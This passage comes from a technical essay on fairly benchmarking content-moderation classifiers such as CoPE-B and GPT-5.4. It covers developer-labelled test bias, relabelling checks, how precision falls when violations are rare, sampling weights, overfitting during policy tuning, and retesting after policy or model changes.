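| CoPE-B | 76% | 85% | 80% |
| CoPE-A | 67% | 91% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56% | 94% | 70% |
| Gemma 4 26B (the model CoPE-B is based on) | 48% | 100% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 97% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 46% | 94% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 100% | 58% |

Zentropi doesn't give the size of this set, but all the recall scores fit a set with 33 violations. On that basis, GPT-5.4 caught all 33 and flagged about 47 other posts, while CoPE-B caught 28 and flagged nine others.

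GPT-5.4 may have applied the policy badly. Chakrabarti and colleagues define toxicity narrowly, as incivility directed at other participants in the conversation. A model that applied the broader everyday meaning would also flag a rude remark about a politician who isn't taking part. If so, GPT-5.4 mislabelled the 47 posts, and CoPE-B's training taught it to follow the definition.

Alternatively, the labels may be narrower than the text of the policy. Some of the 47 posts would then be violations labelled as non-violations, and GPT-5.4 would be marked wrong for correctly flagging them. CoPE-B would have learned to miss them too, because Zentropi's team wrote its training policies and produced its training labels.

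Perfect recall with low precision fits both readings. Every model from another developer has a precision of 56% or lower, but this doesn't help much to decide between the readings. If the models all flagged the same posts, the text might support flagging them, or the models might all apply the same broad definition of toxicity. The result for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is a little more informative, because OpenAI trained it to follow written policies and it still flagged many posts that the labels allow.

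Blind relabelling would distinguish between the two interpretations. People from outside the company would judge the 47 posts against the policy, with other posts mixed in so that they couldn't guess which ones were in dispute. GPT-5.4 would overtake CoPE-B if they found at least 11 violations among the 47 and CoPE-B had flagged none of those. Even if all nine of CoPE-B's supposed errors turned out to be violations that GPT-5.4 had also flagged, 22 violations among the 47 would be enough.

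An evaluator could also add a sentence to the policy: "Insults aimed at people who are not taking part in the conversation are allowed." If GPT-5.4 then stopped flagging most of the 47 posts, the original policy was probably unclear on this point, and the labels reflected a decision that wasn't in the text given to the model. If it still flagged posts that the new sentence plainly allows, it would be failing to follow the policy.

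Toxicity also determines which model scores higher overall. Averaged over all seven topics, CoPE-B has an F1 of 81% and GPT-5.4 has 78%. Without toxicity, GPT-5.4 is ahead by about half a point.

### Where rivals beat CoPE-B

Strongly favourable labels should put the developer's classifier ahead nearly everywhere. They don't do so here, since at least one outside model beats CoPE-B on five of the seven topics:

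| Topic | CoPE-B | Gemma 4 26B | Best model from another developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 76% | 81% | 87% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Harassment | 72% | 65% | 75% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Hate speech | 87% | 86% | 91% (GPT-5.4) |
| Self-harm | 93% | 84% | 94% (GPT-5-mini) |
| Sexual content | 81% | 87% | 92% (gpt-oss-120b) |
| Toxicity | 80% | 65% | 70% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Violence | 75% | 63% | 66% (GPT-5.4) |

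The last column slightly overstates the rivals' strength because it takes the best of many scores, and some of the sets are small. The recall scores for drugs, for example, are consistent with a set containing only 30 violations. The comparison with Gemma 4 doesn't have this problem. Zentropi's training lowered the model's F1 on drugs and sexual content, even though Zentropi also labelled the test set. This would be hard to explain if learning Zentropi's labelling habits greatly improved scores on every topic.

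CoPE-A provides similar evidence. It dates from 2024, before the company described the LLM-assisted relabelling that produced CoPE-B's training labels. If the new test labels strongly favoured a model trained on similar labels, CoPE-B should score well above CoPE-A, but they average 81% and 80% respectively. Zentropi also reports that CoPE-B does worse on sexual content, when it could have tuned the policy and published a better score. To address this, it suggests that users write a policy that is "well-matched to your golden dataset".

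These results are evidence against a large bias across the whole test, but not against a bias on particular topics. CoPE-B's biggest leads are on toxicity and violence. Favourable labels and a real ability to follow the policy text would both help CoPE-B most on policies that depart from ordinary usage, so the size of a lead can't show which explanation is right.

### Models on their makers' test sets

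Other developers' models also tend to do best on their own makers' tests. Feng and colleagues tested their own AdaGuard and its competitor DynaGuard on both teams' test sets. These are the accuracies, with GPT-5.2 for comparison:

| Model | AdaptiveSafety (by AdaGuard's makers) | DynaBench (by DynaGuard's makers) |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |

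AdaGuard leads DynaGuard by 25 points on AdaptiveSafety, its own developers' test set, but trails it by three points on DynaBench. When models must name exactly the right rules, AdaGuard scores 77.1% on AdaptiveSafety, compared with 52.7% for GPT-5.2, but 70.7% on DynaBench, compared with 82.9% for GPT-5.2.

Differences between the tasks could explain much of this. Most of AdaptiveSafety consists of records of agents using tools, whereas DynaGuard was trained on dialogues. DynaGuard's advantage on DynaBench can't be very large, as GPT-5.2 beats it there. GPT-5.2's errors are more suspicious. It flagged about 42% of the compliant items in AdaptiveSafety but only 9% in DynaBench, so it doesn't flag too much in general.

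One labelling convention may explain some of these flags. In AdaptiveSafety, a malicious request in an agent's record doesn't count as a violation unless the agent itself breaks a rule. AdaGuard learned this convention from thousands of examples. If GPT-5.2's instructions didn't make it clear, GPT-5.2 would have flagged many records labelled compliant. Blind relabelling of about 200 of the flagged records labelled compliant would show whether their labels follow from the policies.

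Pham and colleagues compared three specialised models, each of which has a test set by some or all of the same people. Wen and colleagues made PolicyGuard as well as PolicyGuardBench. AgentDoG, which judges agents' records, shares several authors with ATBench, a test made of such records. These are the F1 scores, with those on the makers' own sets in bold:

| Model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
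|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-4B | **71.1%** | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 7.1% | **87.6%** | 72.0% |
| DynaGuard-4B | 60.5% | 59.3% | **75.5%** |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5% | 81.8% | 76.9% |

Each specialised model beats the other two on its makers' test set. AgentDoG and PolicyGuard also beat GPT-5.2 on their makers' sets but trail it on the other two. DynaGuard trails GPT-5.2 on all three sets, but by the smallest margin on DynaBench, its makers' set. AgentDoG scores 65.9% on DynaBench, the same as a program that flags every dialogue, so the score is not evidence that AgentDoG can apply those policies. Pham and colleagues make a competing model, UniGuard, but none of these test sets is theirs, so they had no reason to favour one of the specialised models over another.

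PolicyGuard's 7.1% on ATBench is too low for unfavourable labels to explain. The model evidently can't do the task in that format. A model's advantage on its developer's test set therefore has at least three sources: training on the right kind of task, familiarity with the policies, and any errors it shares with the labels. Only the shared errors make the test unfair, although an adopter with a different task would lose the benefit of all three.

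An experiment with UniGuard isolates part of the second. Pham and colleagues added training examples built from the policies in PolicyGuardBench's training data, without changing the model or the training method:

| Model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGuard | 66.4% | 64.8% | 74.9% |
| UniGuard with the benchmark's policies | 66.5% | 70.3% | 75.3% |

The extra examples raised F1 by 5.5 points on PolicyGuardBench and by less than half a point on the other two. So even if every label is right, a developer that trains on policies resembling its test policies can gain several points that an adopter with different policies would not get.

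### QwenGuard and the same training data

Image classifiers provide a closer comparison, because two of them learned from the same data. QwenGuard-7B comes from the project that also built LlavaGuardBench. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* compares it with SafeGuard-VL-RL, a model that the paper's own team trained on the same data by reinforcement learning:

| Model | LlavaGuardBench | UnsafeBench | SafeEditBench |
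|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model | 57.1% | 41.7% | 48.7% |
| QwenGuard-7B | 84.6% | 43.6% | 32.8% |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL | 71.8% | 62.4% | 45.6% |

QwenGuard is 13 points ahead of SafeGuard-VL-RL on its makers' benchmark and 19 points behind on UnsafeBench. Both models had the same training data, so access to the right labels can't explain the difference. The team concludes that QwenGuard overfitted to the annotation style and policy assumptions of that data. A model overfitted in this way will score highly on any test labelled in the same style.

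SafeEditBench uses images from LlavaGuard's test set and edited copies of them, so unfamiliar images can't explain QwenGuard's low score. However, some of the benchmark's policies are deliberately strange, and the general-purpose model didn't reach 50% either. QwenGuard's reported overall score of 32.8% is also slightly uncertain, because its scores at the five levels of strictness average 36.1%.

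The UnsafeBench result warrants more caution. The dataset has no explicit policy, so the team supplied OpenAI's content policy, which may not match the labels. In one of the team's examples, QwenGuard answered a simple multiple-choice question with a safety assessment in its usual format, so it may also have done badly on prompts that differed from its training. SafeGuard-VL-RL was tested with the same policy and labels, but it had the advantage of being tested by its own developers, who had an interest in promoting it.

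### Can only the owner say what a policy means?

A developer might reply that outsiders can't correct its labels because it wrote the policies, so only it knows what they are supposed to mean. By that reasoning, if outside readers think a rude remark about a politician is toxic and Zentropi says it isn't, the readers are wrong by definition.

The reply is right that the policy's owner decides the intended reading, but that authority supports only labels the owner has considered. Nobody reviewed the CoPE-A labels that stayed the same in every pass. To test the reply, the developer's policy writers could relabel a random sample without seeing the existing labels or any classifier's outputs. If they disagreed with 8% of the labels, those labels would be wrong by the developer's own standard.

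The reply also conflicts with Chakrabarti and colleagues' own requirement that independent readers of a policy reach nearly the same labels. If outsiders who read the policy carefully can't reproduce its owner's labels, the policy fails that requirement, and the labels depend on something that isn't in the text.

A classifier that matches labels outsiders can't reproduce from the policy text may have learned the policy owner's unwritten habits in training. Suppose the owner rules on 100 borderline posts, and careful outsiders with only the text agree with 60 of the rulings. A rival classifier agrees with 62, and the developer's own classifier with 90. The developer's classifier may be unusually good at applying the text, but it is more likely to have learned the owner's habits from training labels by the same people. This knowledge is useful to an adopter that takes over the developer's policy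 and wants the developer's reading of it, but useless or even harmful to one with its own policy and unwritten habits.

A developer can report how often the classifier agrees with the policy's owner, which shows how well it reproduces the developer's reading of the policy. The developer can also report agreement on only the posts where the owner and the outsiders gave the same verdict, which shows how well the classifier applies what the policy text makes clear.

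### Checks on a developer's labels

Relabelling has to include items on which the classifier agreed with the label, because errors shared by the two occur only there. In the example at the start of this section, the developer's classifier agrees with 910 labels, 80 of which are wrong. Outside readers who relabelled a random 200 of the 910 would find about 18 errors. The rival agrees with 820 labels, ten of which are wrong, so a random 200 would contain two or three errors. A large difference between these two error rates is direct evidence that the labels favour one system.

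The evaluator can then correct the scores. Suppose the readers also relabel a sample of the 90 items on which the developer's classifier disagreed with the label, and find that the classifier was right on 22% of them. About 91% of its agreements were right, so

estimated accuracy = 0.91 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.22 = 85%

which is its true accuracy.

An evaluator who only wants to know which of two classifiers is better can relabel just the items on which they disagree, since only those affect the gap between them. If the two classifiers in the example never make the same mistake, they disagree on 250 items, and the rival is right on 150 of them. In a sample of 200, the rival would be right on about 60%, with a margin of error of about seven points.

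However, these items are often hard to label, as the poor agreement between ModerationBench's researchers showed. Several people should therefore label each item separately, and the evaluator should report how many items they disagreed on. The labellers need the full policy, including any convention the developer's labellers followed. They should not see the existing labels, the classifiers' verdicts or the models' explanations, since a fluent explanation can make a wrong verdict look reasonable. They should also work without a language model's help, which may bring back the shared errors the check is meant to find.

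Developers can avoid the bias from later revisions by finalizing the labels before running any system. A developer can publish a checksum of the label file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and release the file itself with the results. To correct mistakes found afterwards fairly, the developer should review every item on which any system disagreed with the label, along with a random sample of items on which all the systems agreed with it. It should then publish each system's score under both the old and the new labels. If Zentropi had done this in 2026, readers could see how much the new labels alone had changed each model's score.

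Prompts need a similar rule. Each developer could write the prompt for its own model, using a small set of practice items with the same policies. If a rival developer won't take part, the tester can try several prompts on the practice items and keep the best. Publishing the prompts would also help resolve discrepancies like 3.7% versus 70.4% for the same model on DynaBench.

For a stronger check, two developers can exchange test sets. Each builds a set with its own policies, content and labels, and both models are tested on both sets. If each set favoured its developer's model by the same amount, averaging the score gaps between the models on the two sets would cancel the bias. AdaGuard's lead of 25.4 points on AdaptiveSafety and its deficit of 3.3 on DynaBench average to a lead of about 11 points. This estimate is rough because the two sets test different tasks and one team ran both tests.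 An exchange works better if the developers first agree on the kind of content and the length of the policies, and include a model that neither of them built.

Exchanging test sets won't reveal labelling errors that both sets share. If both developers label with the same language model, their classifiers may learn the same misreadings, and each will then do well on the other's test. Developers who exchange test sets should therefore disclose which models they used for labelling, and have people relabel a sample of each set without using a model.

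## Testing on the adopter's own policy and content

Even a fair comparison of two developers' classifiers uses policies that an adopter may never enforce. When Zentropi released CoPE-B-A4B in May 2026, ROOST, which promotes open safety tools, wrote that the field lacks reliable benchmarks for safety models and that user-written policies make benchmarking even harder. An adopter therefore needs its own golden set.

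Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, calls policy interpretation the hardest part of making moderation systems work. The adopter owns its policy and can settle how to interpret it, so its carefully considered labels define the intended reading for its own use. The adopter also has no stake in the classifier's reputation, although the staff who chose it may want it to do well.

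A test on the adopter's own policy and content can still be biased, because the adopter can fit its policy to the classifier. Zentropi's tools for optimising a policy, for example, work from the adopter's golden set. Improving the wording is harmless, but edits can also change the policy's meaning. Suppose a platform prohibits sarcastic insults, the classifier misses most of them, and the team deletes the rule. If the team also relabels those posts as allowed, the score rises while users see more abuse. Deleting the rule may be a sensible compromise, but it changes the policy, and scoring the final version against the original labels would reveal that change.

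### A golden set for a teen self-harm policy

Vys' *[What It Takes] To Write LLM-Friendly Content Moderation Policy* describes a golden set that the child-safety organisation built for a policy on suicide and self-harm. The policy has four zones. Platforms always remove Zone 1 content. Zone 2 content stays up with a warning but doesn't appear in feeds, search results or recommendations. Zone 3 content has the same limits but no warning, and Zone 4 content has no limits. One version covers ages 13 to 17, and a stricter one covers ages 13 to 15.

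Vys labelled more than 1,100 items under both versions. Active suicidal ideation is in Zone 1 for the younger group and Zone 2 for the wider one, so these posts are policy flips on removal. Passive ideation moves from Zone 2 to Zone 3, a change that a test of removal alone would miss. CoPE-B-A4B returns only a 1 or a 0, so an adopter using it would need a separate question and score for each boundary between zones.

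Vys also accepted a greater risk of over-removal for younger teenagers, because the evidence that stories of recovery help them was uncertain. An adopter that shares this view should weight recall more heavily than precision in Zone 1, whereas F1 weights them equally.

Vys oversampled Zone 1 content because it is rare and a random sample would have contained too few examples. In the first part of its two-part account, Vys doesn't report what share of the dataset was Zone 1, where the content came from, or how often the labellers agreed. It describes using the dataset both to calibrate the model and to validate the system, and mentions no separate items for the final score. A platform that borrows the policy could practise on these labels, but it would still need to test on its own posts.

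### Why precision falls when violations are rare

A test set with many violations gives a higher precision than the adopter will see in use. If π is the share of posts that violate the policy (the prevalence), r is recall, and f is the false-positive rate, meaning the share of allowed posts that the classifier flags, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. In a test of 1,000 posts, half of them violations, it catches 450 violations and wrongly flags 25 posts, so its precision is 95%. If 1% of 10,000 posts are violations, it catches 90 and wrongly flags 495, so its precision falls to 15%.

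| Share of posts that violate the policy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 90% | 92% |
| 10% | 67% | 90% | 77% |
| 2.7% (as in ModerationBench's random posts) | 33% | 90% | 49% |
| 1% | 15% | 90% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 90% | 3% |

At a prevalence of 1%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% before half the flags were correct.

The formula gives only a rough forecast, because recall and the false-positive rate also depend on the content. Test builders often choose allowed posts that resemble violations, whereas most posts on a platform are plainly harmless. The false-positive rate may therefore be well below 5% on the platform, so the adopter has to measure it on its own traffic.

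Many adopters won't run the classifier on every post. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with ROOST, recommends a small, fast classifier as a first filter. Adopters who use one should test the filter and the main classifier together, because the filter affects both precision and recall. Suppose 1% of posts are violations, and the main classifier has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Without a filter, its precision is 15%. If the filter passes on 5% of posts, including 95% of the violations, 19% of the posts that reach the main classifier are violations, and its precision rises to 81% if its error rates stay the same. But its false-positive rate will probably rise, because the allowed posts that pass the filter are the ones that look like violations. At a false-positive rate of 20%, precision would be 51%. The main classifier can't catch violations that the filter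 discards, so the whole system's recall would be 95% × 90%, or about 86%.

### Sampling real traffic

A golden set needs enough violations to measure recall, but it must also represent ordinary posts. An adopter can meet both needs by dividing its traffic into groups, sampling some more heavily than others, and recording each sampled post's sampling weight, which is the number of real posts it represents.

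Suppose a platform has a million posts a month, and users or an older filter have flagged 20,000 of them. It samples 500 posts from each group, labels them, and then runs the classifier:

| | Flagged posts | All other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the month | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Posts sampled | 500 | 500 |
| Weight of each sampled post | 40 | 1,960 |
| Violations in the sample | 200 | 1 |
| Violations the classifier caught | 190 | 0 |
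| Allowed posts it wrongly flagged | 30 | 5 |

Without weights, recall is 190 of 201, or 95%, and precision is 84%. With weights, the sample represents 9,960 violations, of which the classifier caught 7,600, so recall is 76%. It also wrongly flagged the equivalent of 11,000 allowed posts, so precision is 41%.

The weighted recall is very uncertain, however, because the single missed violation among the other posts represents 1,960 violations. If the classifier had caught it, recall would be 96%. The platform should sample many more posts from that group and report recall for each group separately.

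If the adopter finds likely violations with the classifier it is about to test, the sample will contain few of the violations that the classifier misses. Candidates can also come from user reports, successful appeals, keyword searches and a different model. The sample should cover several weeks, since a single news story or spam campaign may dominate one day's posts.

### How many violations the test needs

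Recall depends only on the violations, so their number determines its margin of error. Rearranging the usual confidence-interval formula gives the number of violations needed for a margin of ±d:

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / d²

For an expected recall of 90% and a margin of five points, the test needs 139 violations. If 1% of posts are violations, a random sample would need about 13,900 posts to include that many. If 40% are violations, as in the flagged posts above, about 350 posts would be enough. However, that sample would measure recall only on violations that had already been flagged. A margin of three points requires 385 violations, or about 38,500 random posts. With only 30 violations, the margin would be about 11 points.

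For the most serious violations, an adopter may want an upper limit on the classifier's miss rate even if it missed none in the test. If the test included n such violations, the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3/n. A classifier that catches all 60 violations in a test could therefore still miss up to about 5% in use. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 violations with no misses.

### Labelling before running the classifier

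The adopter should finish labelling before anyone sees the classifier's verdicts. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) show what can happen otherwise in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a study in which 410 crowdworkers assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. Some worked unaided, and others saw themes that GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 had suggested. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

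The suggestions did not make the crowdworkers faster but did make them more confident in most conditions. The crowdworkers adopted many of the suggestions, which changed the distribution of labels. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels to score the language models, the models' measured performance rose significantly. The crowdworkers were labelling themes with no single right answer, so the effect may be weaker for a policy team applying its own clear rule, and it is likely to be strongest on borderline posts.

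Labelling posts by hand before running the classifier also exposes gaps in the policy. The sample spam policy in OpenAI's guide has the levels SP0, SP2, SP3 and SP4. The classifier is supposed to lower the severity by one level when a case is unclear, but an unclear SP2 post would drop to SP1, which doesn't exist. A person labelling such a post would have to ask whether it counts as spam, and the policy's owner could then fix the text. If the classifier had run first, people might have accepted its answer without noticing the gap.

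### Tuning and reporting on different items

Once the labels are final, the adopter should divide the golden set at random into a tuning part and a reporting part, keeping copies of the same message, and posts from the same thread, in the same part. The adopter can run the classifier on the tuning part as often as needed, editing the policy after each run. It then runs the classifier with the final policy once on the reporting part and publishes that score. The sample sizes above apply only to the reporting part.

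OpenAI recommends dividing a policy into four sections: instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. It advises writers to avoid words such as "generally" and to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Early tests suggested that gpt-oss-safeguard works best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens (words or parts of words), though it can handle about 10,000. Adding policies to a prompt causes "small but meaningful" losses of accuracy, so an adopter that plans to use five policies at once should test all five together.

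OpenAI also suggests including four to six short examples in the policy that fall near the boundary between allowed and prohibited content. The adopter should take these from the tuning part of the golden set and exclude them from that part's score, because an example whose answer appears in the policy can no longer test the classifier.

Editing a policy until the classifier matches a set of labels inflates the score on those labels, partly through luck. Suppose ten wordings are all 85% accurate in the long run, and a team tests each on the same 200 posts. If the wordings produced independent errors, the highest of the ten scores would average about 89%. Wordings of the same policy tend to produce errors on the same posts, so the real effect is smaller, but choosing the highest score still favours a wording that got lucky on those posts.

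The other is patching, which means adding a narrow sentence for each error. At 85% accuracy, the classifier gets 30 of the 200 posts wrong. If the team fixes 15 of these errors with sentences such as "telling a stranger that their English is good is a violation", accuracy on the 200 posts rises to 92.5% but may not improve at all on new posts. *TextReg* (2026), a paper on automatic prompt writing, associates this kind of overfitting with prompts that grow longer and accumulate instructions that fit only particular samples.

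In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) measured how much accuracy is inflated on the items used to choose a prompt. GPT-5 revised the prompts over up to three rounds. The researchers used some labelled items to guide the revisions and choose the best prompt, and kept others for the final test. Across 17 runs that produced an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the items used for choosing and 5.2 points on the test items. In three of the 12 runs where accuracy improved on the items used for choosing, it fell on the test items.

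None of the five benchmarks is about content moderation. The closest involves deciding whether a statement is hearsay under US law, which also requires a yes-or-no verdict under a rule. On that benchmark, GPT-4o-mini gained 12 points on the items used for selection and lost two on the test. The selection set had only 25 items, so a 12-point gain is three items, and individual results like this one are noisy. A separate experiment shows how large the problem can become, with accuracy of 95.3% when the optimiser received the test items as feedback and 73.4% when it didn't.

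Small golden sets need the most care, since *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that overfitting is common where data is scarce. Even items held out for reporting protect against overfitting only once. If the team edits the policy after a disappointing result and reruns the same items, it has started tuning on them and needs new posts for the next report.

### Retesting after a policy change

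An adopter that changes its policy has to revise the affected golden labels and rerun the classifier on every post in the reporting part. The overall score can hide a failure to follow the change. Suppose a classifier got 90% of 1,000 posts right under the old policy, and a revision reverses the correct verdict on 50 posts, 45 of which the classifier had right. If the classifier ignores the revision, it now gets those 45 wrong and the other 5 right, and it still gets 855 of the remaining 950 right. Its overall accuracy drops only to 86%, although it gets 90% of the affected posts wrong.

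*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test of this kind at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social-media company. Twenty expert moderators labelled 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women as safe, low-risk, medium-risk or high-risk. The researchers then added four exemptions to the policy, including one for factual discussion of an individual that doesn't generalise to a whole gender. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The test set had 5,000 posts.

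CaseLaw, the system the researchers built, never reads the policy. It finds the labelled posts most similar to a new one and lets them vote on its label. After a revision, moderators update the affected labels in its library. These are the average recall scores over the four risk levels:

| System | Old policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG, a fine-tuned model that also retrieves examples | 78.6% | 66.1% |
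| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5 | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 with policy information in its prompt | 49.8% | 46.1% |

CaseLaw lost about one point, while the fine-tuned systems lost 11 to 13. CaseLaw's advantage depends on new human labels, because its library held 40,000 posts and a fifth of all labels had changed. It is also the researchers' own system, tested on their own dataset, so this platform had a stake in the result.

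The last row is closest to a policy-conditioned classifier. Its score dropped by under four points, but a model that ignored the revision could score almost the same. It would keep its correct answers on the 80% of posts whose labels stayed the same, and on the rest only its former errors could become correct. If we treat average recall as accuracy, the prompted model could ignore the revision and still score about 40% to 50%, and the fine-tuned model about 61% to 66%. Both models' actual scores fall within these ranges, so the averages can't show whether either followed the new exemptions. Lu and colleagues had the labels to check this but did not report a score for the changed posts alone.

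After revising its policy, an adopter should report the classifier's accuracy on posts whose labels changed and the share of verdicts on the other posts that stayed correct. To find the affected posts, Lu and colleagues suggest searching by keyword and by similarity to a few typical examples, then having moderators check the results. The adopter should also relabel a random sample of the remaining posts, in case the search missed some. If a narrow revision affects only a handful of posts in the golden set, the adopter has to collect more affected posts.

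OpenAI recommends running a revised policy through gpt-oss-safeguard before introducing it, to find definitions that are too broad. The run shows which verdicts would change, and reviewers can check those quickly. It misses posts whose verdict should have changed but didn't, so it can't replace the golden labels.

### Retesting after a model change

A new version of the classifier can be better on average but worse for a particular adopter. CoPE-B-A4B's average F1 is one point higher than CoPE-A's, but its precision on sexual content is 69%, compared with CoPE-A's 98%. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study by Ma and colleagues of toxicity detection with hosted language models. In 87.9% of the cases where an update improved overall accuracy, some previously correct verdicts became wrong. The adopter should therefore run both versions on the same golden set and read the posts that only the new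 version gets wrong.

The same test is needed after a change of settings. When gpt-oss-120b used low instead of default reasoning effort, its recall on Zentropi's self-harm set fell from 87% to 79%.

Thresholds need a separate check if an adopter acts on the probability that a classifier assigns to its answer. For example, some adopters might remove a post automatically when that probability is above 0.9 and send less certain cases to a person. Zentropi warns that CoPE-B-A4B is more confident than CoPE-A on average, so old thresholds do not carry over directly. Suppose the old model scored 70% of violations and 1% of allowed posts above 0.9, and the new model scores 85% and 4% above it. If 1% of posts are violations, keeping the threshold at 0.9 would lower the precision of automatic removals from 41% to 18%.

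To recalibrate, the adopter runs the new model on the tuning part and uses the sampling weights to find the threshold score that only 1% of allowed posts exceed. It then measures precision and recall at that threshold on the reporting part. With 500 allowed posts of equal weight, five posts would determine the threshold, so the tuning part should contain several thousand allowed posts. Ordinary allowed posts are plentiful and usually quick to label. If the adopter also rewords the policy for the new model, it should finish the wording before recalibrating, since changing the text can change the scores.
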